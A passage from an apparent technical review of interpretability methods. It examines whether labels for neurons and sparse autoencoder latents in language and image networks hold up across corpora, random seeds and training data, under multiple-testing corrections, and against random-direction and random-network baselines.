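Pooling corpora often adds little, because the top activations may all come from one of them. Suppose a neuron's ten strongest activations lie between 0.80 and 0.95 in Quora questions and between 0.60 and 0.75 in novels. If a researcher pools the two corpora, the top ten will all be Quora questions, and the label will be the same as if the novels had been left out. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of BERT neurons' top ten activations in two corpora and found that they overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, pooling the two corpora would have produced a top ten drawn entirely from one.

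Neo and colleagues checked where their prompts came from and found that all 50 sets they examined drew on at least two parts of the Pile, and most drew on four or more. This is some evidence that the sets weren't completely dominated by one kind of text, but it doesn't show the proportions, and 19 of the 20 prompts in a set could still come from one part. They also acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

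The argument from next-token neurons concerns a neuron's effect on the output, which can stay the same even when the inputs that activate it differ. In GPT-2 Large, one attention head activates the neuron for "number" in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another activates it in phrases such as "passport number". Top examples from music journalism could suggest the label "chart positions", while examples from official forms could suggest "identification documents". A label such as "text in which the next word is likely to be 'number'" might fit both, but someone would have to think of it. Neo and colleagues also picked only the 40 neurons per layer that matched a word most closely, so even if the argument succeeded, it would not extend to most neurons.

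GPT-4's descriptions scored an average of 0.575 on new prompts, where guessing would give 0.5. These prompts were again top-activating and came from the same data mixture. Testing the descriptions on each part of the Pile separately would settle the matter, but the study did not do this.

Keeping the corpora apart is therefore better than pooling them. A researcher can write the label from one corpus, leave the wording alone and score it on each of the others. The result needs some care, because a corpus may contain hardly any examples of the labelled property. If novels seldom mention song titles, then the top sentences in novels must be about something else, and this would not refute "song titles" as a label for neuron 221. Two further checks can tell whether the label is wrong:

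- **Strength:** if sentences about people emptying their pockets activate the neuron as strongly as questions about songs do, the label is too narrow.
- **Rare cases:** if the few sentences in novels that do mention song titles leave the neuron inactive, the label is too broad.

The neurons that seem most closely linked to a behaviour can also differ between datasets. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a search for neurons that predict when Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, will give a false answer. For each of three question-answering datasets, a classifier selected a small set of neurons. No neuron was in all three sets, yet each classifier still worked to some extent on the other datasets. This could happen if many neurons carry similar information, because a classifier limited to a few neurons could then select different ones each time and predict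 almost equally well.

### Whether the same latents appear with a new seed

Anyone who downloads BERT can find the same neuron 221. Latents are less permanent, because they come from a separate round of training that starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If latents are the network's own basic units, training with another seed should find the same ones.

Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds, even though changing the seed also changed the text used. Other early work found that two autoencoders for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents, but both were smaller than many later autoencoders and of an older type.

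*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed.

The order of latents in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match the latents in one autoencoder with those in the other. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. An algorithm paired every latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent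 as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and 0.7 means an angle of about 46 degrees.

Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Two larger autoencoders, each with 131,000 latents and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared just 30%.

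A latent with a high-scoring label did not always have a close match in the autoencoder trained with the other seed. One latent's label, about definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91 on the detection test. Its nearest partner under the other seed had a similarity of only 0.27 and a label about punctuation and short connecting words, which scored 0.46. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it is not typical, and shared latents had higher label scores on average. But someone who trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the "legal" latent.

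### Which latents recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had one with a similar decoder direction, using the same threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were stable (recurring in at least 95% of the runs), and 10% were unstable (recurring in at most 5%). These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match.

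Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Stability also depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. The main experiment used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input and set the rest to zero. In an older ReLU autoencoder, which limits activity with a penalty like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% unstable. But it reconstructed the layer less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active latents.

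Removing unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents because they were active less often.

Stable and unstable latents also had different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents, as in "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", but in only 11% of labels for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. In a test with 50 latents of each kind, GPT-5 could tell them apart from the label alone with 88% accuracy. But in a real autoencoder, stable latents are about five times as common as unstable ones. If GPT-5 made errors at the same rate on both kinds, around four in ten of the latents it flagged as unstable would really be stable. A label about a few letters is therefore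 a reason to check another seed, but isn't enough to conclude that the latent is unstable.

An unstable latent may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one autoencoder, taken together, covered nearly the same region of activation space as those of another. The two autoencoders may be dividing up that region differently, just as two people can choose different pairs of axes for the same flat surface. To test whether this could cause instability, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though all of them were in the data. For latents like these, a label describes one of several equally good ways of dividing up the region.

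### Whether the same latents appear with other data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted shared latents by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. One of the types they tested, BatchTopK, resembles TopK but applies its limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each input.

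| Network and autoencoder type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Average label scores did not reflect these differences. With 25 million tokens, the scores for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B were not significantly below those of the reference (p = 0.37), although only 17% of latents were shared. Two autoencoders can therefore have similar average label scores even when most of their latents differ.

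Ghosh and colleagues also report a looser measure, which requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree but sets no minimum similarity. By this measure, 67% of the BatchTopK latents for Gemma-2-2B had a counterpart even at 5 million tokens. But a counterpart can have a very different label. In one ReLU example with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the label changed from words about medical topics such as cancer to mathematical expressions and code. In another, with a similarity above 0.8, both labels described comparative adjectives. A reported match therefore means little unless the similarity threshold is also given.

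It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from having less data without comparing two autoencoders that both trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that even those would share well under half of their latents in some networks. The autoencoders that Ghosh and colleagues compared may also have had the same seed. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched latents have identical index numbers, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. If the seed was the same, the shares in the table are probably higher than they would be if the seed had changed too.

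More data will not necessarily make every latent reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents, but only if a single best set of latents exists and training finds it. No single best set exists for Gerasimov and colleagues' plane of interchangeable directions.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that latents depend more on the seed, and carry over less well between datasets, when the training text is unlike what the language model normally handles. It proposes training on text that the model itself has generated. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly retrained. The resulting autoencoder had mostly stable latents and reconstructed the layer almost as well as before.

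### What counts as the same latent

Two latents can point in similar directions and still behave differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares what each one adds to the network's activations. The size of the mismatch, relative to what the original latent adds, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ measures how far the two latents are active on the same inputs, and r is the strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. A perfect match has c = ρ = r = 1 and a mismatch of zero. At the usual threshold of c = 0.7, the mismatch is 0.6 even if the latents are active on exactly the same inputs with the same strength. No value of r or ρ brings it below 0.51. The threshold is far above what random directions would reach, but it accepts pairs that differ considerably.

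Li tested matched pairs more directly by removing each latent from an image network and comparing the changes in the output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the original change. Across three settings, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches. The autoencoders had trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million activations, so Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest more data might have raised the pass rate.

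Li also wanted to know whether matched latents would keep the same name, but too few of them could be named from the available object annotations. For a single label, a researcher can check this by training a second autoencoder with a new seed, finding the latent that most closely matches the original, and scoring the original label on that latent's activations. The seeds must differ. According to Paulo and Belrose, every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, so agreement within that collection is weaker evidence than it appears. If no close match exists, the label may still describe the original latent accurately, but it is poor evidence that the network represents the labelled property as a separate unit.

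## Correcting for the number of neurons and labels tried

Some labels fail on new text because the pattern they describe was a coincidence. Ten sentences could share any of thousands of things, so a reader will sometimes find a theme even in sentences drawn at random. Standard statistical corrections for this problem reliably remove weak coincidences, but a label can pass the strictest of them and still be wrong.

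### How often chance produces a pattern

Suppose 1% of sentences mention weddings. The probability that at least three of ten random sentences do so is

C(10,3) × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ + … ≈ 0.00011,

where C(10,3) = 120 is the number of ways to pick three sentences from ten, and the dots stand for the much smaller probabilities of four or more. This is about one chance in 9,000. But a reader who is looking for any theme at all would have been just as satisfied with trains or cheese. Among 10,000 independent concepts that each occur in 1% of sentences, about one will appear in at least three of the ten.

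The table extends this to longer matches and to the 307,200 neurons that OpenAI labelled. It assumes each neuron's list is a random draw of ten sentences.

| Sentences that share the concept | Probability for one concept | Chance patterns expected for one neuron | Chance patterns expected for 307,200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 350,000 |
| 4 or more | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 6,100 |
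| 5 or more | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 74 |
| 6 or more | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000002 | 0.6 |
| 7 or more | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.00000001 | 0.004 |

Coincidences are much more likely with common concepts. A concept that occurs in 5% of sentences will appear by chance in at least three of ten sentences about 1.2% of the time, so a reader who checks about 90 such concepts can expect one to match.

When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators 29 random sets of ten sentences, both annotators found a property shared by at least three sentences in 4 of the sets. Chance would produce that rate if annotators could recognize about 13 independent concepts that each appear in 5% of sentences, or about 1,300 that each appear in 1%.

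### Three ways to correct

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with *m* tests a result counts only if its p-value is at most 0.05/*m*. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The guarantee holds whether or not the tests are independent. For one neuron and 10,000 concepts, the threshold is 0.000005. A concept that appears in 1% of all sentences meets it if found in four of the neuron's ten top-activating sentences, but not if found in three. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) points out that every additional test makes it harder to detect any real effect.

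The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those accepted. It has three steps:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *k*-th one its own limit, *k* × 0.05/*m*.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and accept it along with all the smaller ones.

Of the ten invented labels, the six in the table have p-values below 0.05, and the other four have p-values above 0.1.

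| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Passes Bonferroni (0.005) | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |

The third label exceeds its own limit but passes because the fifth is within its limit. A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over all accepted labels, so those that only just pass are more likely to be false than those that pass easily. That may be tolerable in a catalogue of thousands of labels, but less so for a single important claim, such as that a network has a neuron for flattery.

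*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to groups of neurons, notes that the procedure relies on independent tests. Tests of "dog", "pet" and "animal" on the same neuron are not independent. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version allows any kind of dependence, but divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses this version to look for links among 80 neurons. There are 6,320 possible links, so about 316 would pass at 0.05 by chance if none were real. With that many tests, the Benjamini-Yekutieli limits are about nine times stricter than the Benjamini-Hochberg ones.

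A permutation test based on the maximum score deals with dependence more efficiently, because it measures how much the labels overlap:

1. Score every candidate label against the unit's real activations.
2. Shuffle the activations among the inputs, which breaks any real link between activations and labels.
3. Score every label again, and record only the highest score.
4. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times, and accept a label only if its real score beats the highest score in at least 95% of the shuffles.

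Suppose 1,000 candidate labels are really 50 groups of 20 synonyms. A Bonferroni correction would require a score about 3.9 standard errors above chance, while the permutation test would require only about 3.1, as if there were 50 labels. A researcher working with text should shuffle whole documents, with one activation each, rather than single tokens.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses a related method to test around 10,000 autoencoder latents on a few hundred answers to open-ended questions in economics experiments. Each test checks whether a latent is active more often in one group of participants than in another. Instead of shuffling, the method multiplies each answer's deviation from the average by a random number and takes the largest total across all latents. After accepting the strongest latents, it leaves them out and calculates a lower threshold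 for the rest. A researcher who can tolerate a few false discoveries can use, say, the fifth-largest total instead of the largest, which limits the chance of five or more false discoveries. Carlson suggests checking the method by assigning the answers to groups at random, so that every discovery is known to be false.

These corrections apply to the latents, not to their labels. A language model later writes each label from the ten texts that most strongly activate the latent, so a real difference between the groups can still get the wrong label. Carlson therefore scores each label on held-out texts and reports a confidence interval.

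### Which tests to count

All of these methods require specifying which tests belong together. This group is called the family of tests. It should include every test that could have led to the claim, so it depends on the claim. The examples below use the 768 neurons in BERT's last layer and an invented list of 1,000 candidate labels.

| Claim | Family of tests |
|---|---|
| Neuron 221 responds to song titles (the best of 1,000 labels for a neuron picked in advance) | 1,000 |
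| This layer has a neuron for song titles (a label picked in advance) | 768 |
| The neuron with the clearest label responds to song titles | 768,000 |

If the researcher also tried four datasets and three activation thresholds and kept the best result, the last family grows to about 9.2 million. Requiring the label to pass on all four datasets does not enlarge the family, because it makes a false success less likely.

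Labels that a person considered and dropped while reading the examples also belong in the family of tests, but nobody can count them. Testing only the winning label on new inputs, as in the best-of-20 example, avoids this problem because it leaves one test per unit. Someone who does this for 10,000 units must still correct for 10,000 tests.

### Yan and colleagues' error margins

A correction can also show how far a label's measured score might be from its true score. Yan and colleagues derive such a margin for a search over a fixed list of concepts. For accuracy, with *N* concepts and *n* inputs, it is

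r = √( ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*) ),

where δ is the accepted risk of error, here 0.05. With probability 95%, every concept on the list has a measured accuracy within *r* of its true accuracy. The proof uses the same reasoning as Bonferroni, giving each concept a risk of δ/*N* and adding the risks up. It follows that the concept with the highest measured score is at most 2*r* worse than the best one on the list.

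For 1,000 concepts, the margin is 0.023 with 10,000 inputs, 0.23 with 100 and 0.73 with 10. A label that fits all ten inputs could therefore have a true accuracy as low as 0.27. The number of concepts matters much less than the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, increasing the concepts from 1,000 to a million raises the margin only from 0.023 to 0.030.

Yan and colleagues derive similar margins for other measures, but those margins are based on fewer of the inputs. Recall, for example, depends only on the inputs that activate the unit. The table applies their formulas to the "legal terms" unit with a random sample of 10,000 sentences, of which about 10 would activate the unit and about 200 would fit the label. AUC is the probability that a random input that fits the label activates the unit more than a random input that doesn't fit it.

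| Measure | Sentences that count | Margin for one label | Margin for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 201 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Precision | 200 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 196 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Recall | 10 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The last column assumes that all 1,000 labels are about as common as "legal terms". Accuracy has by far the narrowest margin, but it is the least useful measure here, because this poor label has an accuracy of 98%. (Yan and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall".)

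The margins hold only if the inputs are independent random draws and the list of concepts is finite. Top-activating examples are not random draws, because the researcher picked them for their activations, so even the margin of 0.73 does not apply to a label checked on the top ten.

Free-text labels fail the second condition because a person or a language model can write anything. Limiting their length would solve this if a fixed scorer decides which inputs fit each label. A vocabulary of 80,000 words allows about 3 × 10²⁴ five-word labels. For that many labels, the formula gives a margin of 0.055 for accuracy with 10,000 random inputs, which is still usable, but 0.55 with 100 inputs.

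### Several candidate labels instead of one

Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of likely labels for each neuron. They use the bootstrap, which makes a new dataset of the same size by drawing inputs at random from the original with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. They make 100 of these datasets, run a labelling method on each, and add labels to the set, most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. This takes little extra computing time because the network has to process each image only once. For *CLIP-Dissect* on one network, the 100 runs added about 30%.

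They compared *CLIP-Dissect* with *Network Dissection* on three image networks, this time collecting labels until they covered 90% of the runs.

| Network | Method | Runs that gave the most frequent label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | *CLIP-Dissect* | 67% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50 | *Network Dissection* | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | *CLIP-Dissect* | 51% | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | *Network Dissection* | 91% | 1.3 |
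| ConvNeXt-Base | *CLIP-Dissect* | 54% | 5.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | *Network Dissection* | 28% | 7.0 |

In most of these cases, a different sample of images from the same collection would quite often have produced a different label. Some of the different labels may be near-synonyms. For instance, *CLIP-Dissect* labelled one neuron "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" as the number of images varied between 100 and 50,000.

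Yan and colleagues also guarantee that the set contains the right label with at least a certain probability. This guarantee requires the right label to be on the list and to beat every other label by a clear margin. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent trials, each with the same small chance of error. But all the runs draw on one original dataset, so if that dataset is misleading, they will tend to be wrong together.

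Suppose one dataset in ten is so unrepresentative that all 100 bootstrap runs give the wrong label, and the other nine always give the right one. Each run then has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance that all 100 are wrong is also 10%. If the runs were independent, the chance of all 100 being wrong would be 0.1¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

The formula also has what looks like an algebra error. If each run has a 5% chance of error, the version in the main text gives a guarantee of 44% for a set of labels that covers 95 of the 100 runs. The guarantee falls to zero for a set that covers all 100, even though adding labels cannot make a set less likely to contain the right one. The version in the appendix swaps the probabilities of success and error, and gives almost zero even for the set that covers 95 runs. Correcting the formula would not make the runs independent.

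The bootstrap is still a good way to see how much a label depends on which inputs happened to be in the dataset, but it can't detect a bias that runs through the whole dataset. If the dataset contains only Quora questions, neuron 221 will probably seem to detect questions about songs in nearly every bootstrap run.

### INVERT and its p-values

Few labelling methods report a p-value, but INVERT does. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) tested it mainly on a collection of 50,000 images. INVERT chooses from 1,473 concepts, made up of 1,000 object classes and 473 broader categories, and can combine them, as in "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck". It gives each neuron the label with the highest AUC and calculates a p-value for that label with the Mann-Whitney test. In one example, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35,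 while INVERT's own labels for the same neuron had p-values below 0.005.

The test Bykov and colleagues describe is valid for a label fixed in advance, but INVERT picks the best label from a long list. For a neuron unrelated to any of the 1,473 concepts, about 74 concepts would still pass at 0.05 on average, and about seven would pass at 0.005. Labels can also combine concepts, and there are around 10¹¹ ways to write a combination of three, although the search scores only a small fraction of them.

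Combinations that fit very few images are especially risky. If a combination fits only one image, and that image happens to activate the neuron most strongly, the AUC is 1 and the p-value is 0.00004. To prevent this, Bykov and colleagues provide a setting for the minimum share of images a label must fit.

Many of INVERT's labels would still be significant after a correction. A class with 50 images needs an AUC of about 0.68 to pass a Bonferroni correction for all 1,473 concepts and their negations. One neuron in the paper has three alternative labels with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.96, and all three would pass even a correction for 10¹¹ combinations.

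In another example, INVERT labelled a neuron "African chameleon", and the label was statistically significant. Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin-script watermarks, and added both kinds of watermark to the list of concepts. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The first label had passed the test because the neuron responded more to pictures of chameleons than to most other pictures. Correcting for the number of labels tried could not have revealed that a much better label was missing from the list.

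### How many labels survive correction

No study seems to have counted how many free-text labels in a large collection survive correction for the number tried, though two studies of autoencoder latents come close.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested 512 latents of a small language model for a link with the sentiment of film reviews. The method gives every latent a "knockoff", an artificial copy with the same correlations with the other latents but no additional information about sentiment. A classifier then uses both sets to predict sentiment, and a latent passes if it contributes sufficiently more to the prediction than its copy does. With a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of the 512 passed.

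A latent can fail the test because the test was too weak to detect its effect, or because another latent carries the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. The guarantee also depends on modelling the latents with a normal distribution, which fits poorly because they are usually zero. The test does not use labels, so a latent that passes could still have a wrong one.

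*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) comes closer to testing labels. It covers 82,525 latents from Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and searched five databases for known gene groups over-represented among them. This is much like reading a theme off top-activating examples, except that the possible themes come from the databases. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 0.05, 43,241 latents (52%) had at least one match.

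The share of latents with a correct label could be much lower. If the correction was applied to each latent separately, about 5% of latents with no real theme would still get a match. More seriously, the test compares each latent's top 20 genes with 20 genes drawn at random. Genes that work together tend to be active together, so almost anything a latent tracks could bring a group of related genes to the top of its list.

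This kind of comparison has caused serious errors in brain research. *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment* (Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito, 2021) tested groups of genes for links with random patterns in the brain. On average, the standard analysis produced false positives more than 500 times as often as it should have. The groups most prone to false positives were also those published studies reported most often.

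Another of Kendiukhov's results shows that a corrected test can be too easy to pass. In one layer of a second network, scGPT, 2,028 of 2,048 latents (99%) were significantly associated with at least one cell type after correction, so passing is weak evidence about any one latent. Kendiukhov also found that the matches with gene groups did not extend to how genes control each other. In cells where one regulatory gene had been suppressed, the latents that responded matched that gene's known targets in only 3 of 48 cases.

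### Strong patterns that mean little

Correction was enough in the dead salmon study, where noise was the only alternative to rule out. It is not enough for top-activating examples, because they resemble each other even when the unit has no meaning of its own. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, the patterns in top-activating lists covered about seven of the ten sentences on average. If a property occurs in 1% of sentences, the chance of finding it in seven of ten random ones is about 10⁻¹², low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 concepts on each of OpenAI's 307,200 neurons. But random directions in BERT produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so many of their labels would have passed too. All three of the conflicting labels for neuron 221 could also have passed.

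A correction would still remove some of the vaguer labels. A property that occurs in 20% of sentences, such as mentioning a person by name, will appear in at least seven sentences in about one of every 1,200 random lists of ten. A label based on seven matches out of ten for such a property would therefore fail a correction for 1,000 candidate labels.

The null hypothesis is too easy to reject. All the calculations in the table of chance patterns assume that the ten sentences are independent draws, and a list of neighbouring sentences will violate that assumption whether or not the label is right. A very small p-value therefore shows only that the list is not a random sample, which the researcher already knew. It is even weaker evidence about what the network does with the unit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations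 alone do not generally determine the effect of changing a latent, even for latents selected with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A more demanding null hypothesis would allow for the similarity of top-activating examples, for instance by using those of random directions as the baseline.

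## Comparing labels with those of random directions and random networks

The null hypothesis of independent draws is easy to reject, so a randomized baseline replaces it with an experiment. The researcher repeats the whole labelling procedure on something that cannot have the claimed structure, such as a random direction or a network with random weights. If those labels score as well as the original labels, a good score is not evidence of the structure.

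### What each baseline rules out

Researchers can randomize different parts of the procedure, and each choice tests a different mundane explanation for a good label. The table lists the baselines roughly from easiest to hardest to beat.

| Baseline | Random part | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of inputs | The texts or images on the list | People find a theme in almost any list |
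| Shuffled labels | The pairing of labels with units | The label is vague enough to suit many units |
| Random directions | The unit | Any direction in this layer would get an equally good label |
| Random weights | The network | The theme comes from the inputs and survives any network of this design |
| Frozen autoencoder | One part of the autoencoder | The autoencoder would score as well without learning that part |

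A label can do better than one baseline but not another. In BERT, for example, neurons' top-activating sentences do better than random sets of sentences but no better than the top-activating sentences for random directions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists some more targeted baselines. A researcher can reset the weights in one block of layers to see whether a result depends on that block, or use a copy of the network saved partway through training to see when the result appears. A researcher can also rotate a layer's activations at random, which turns every neuron into a random direction without retraining.

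### A p-value from random networks

Méloux and colleagues also describe, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, how to turn such a comparison into a significance test, known as a Monte Carlo test. The researcher calculates a score for the real network, then repeats the entire procedure on *B* networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

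If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p is 1/101, or 0.0099, the smallest value that 100 random networks can give. We add 1 to both counts to include the real network. If training made no difference to the score, the real network would be another random draw and would come first one time in 101.

The test is valid for any number of random networks, but using only a few limits the strength of the evidence. With 20, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. A p-value of 0.0099 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests but not for six. Testing 10,000 latents separately with this correction would take about 200,000 random networks, so testing a single summary, such as the average label score, is more practical.

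Each random run must repeat the selection step used in the real one. If a researcher labels 4,096 latents and displays the one with the best score, each random network should contribute its own best score out of 4,096. This also corrects for the number of latents tried, as a permutation test based on the maximum score does.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes, simple models trained to predict a property from a layer's activations, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing in every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT in any layer, so guessing is too low a baseline for a probe. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In the third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M.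 Predictions from the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, were already fairly good (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38, and probes on the final trained layers did significantly better than probes on random ones.

### Random labels and random directions

Paulo and colleagues used two baselines when they scored latents from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. The first was a random assignment of labels to latents. The second was an untrained autoencoder built from 131,072 random directions, which kept the 50 strongest activations for each token. The table gives median scores on fuzzing, where the scorer judges highlighted tokens, and detection, where it judges whole passages. Guessing would score 0.50.

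| What they scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latents of the untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, counting only the 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Latents of a trained autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The trained latents clearly beat both baselines. The middle half of their fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 for the untrained autoencoder. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.55 and 0.53, about the same as the random directions in Gemma, although a fair comparison would need random directions from Llama.

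These results are compatible with random directions producing coherent lists in BERT. A random direction's ten strongest inputs can share a theme that doesn't predict which other inputs activate it. The annotators in the BERT study judged only the strongest inputs (claim 1), while Paulo and colleagues tested labels on all levels of activation and on inactive text (claim 2).

### Networks with random weights

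An untrained autoencoder leaves open whether a trained one needs a trained network to get good labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by giving the network random weights and training the autoencoder in the usual way. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared four variants of each:

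- the ordinary trained network
- a network with all its weights replaced by random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- the network as it was before any training

In an added noise control, the trained network received random noise in place of each token's embedding. The noise was different each time a token appeared, so the word "dog", for example, had no consistent vector, and labels should have failed.

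For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 random latents. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped in every layer tested, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and this gap was smaller in larger models.

The similarity does not seem to depend on one choice of settings. Heap and colleagues found much the same pattern when they trained autoencoders for the 70-million and 410-million-parameter models on ten times as much text. Label scores also stayed about the same when they used a very small autoencoder on the billion-parameter model, even though that autoencoder reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

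The experiment could still have missed modest differences. If scores vary between latents about as much as they did for Paulo and colleagues, two averages over 100 latents would have to differ by around 0.04 to be statistically distinguishable. Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia models, and they repeated the main experiment with several random seeds only on the smallest one.

#### Latents tied to single tokens

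Heap and colleagues did find a clear difference in what the latents responded to. For each latent, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token *t*. A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3.

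In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it was usually lower and did not rise this way, because most latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. In the largest random networks, the latents that responded to a wider variety of tokens also tended to have lower label scores. The trained network had some latents with both high entropy and high scores, so their labels correctly described something that many different tokens had in common.

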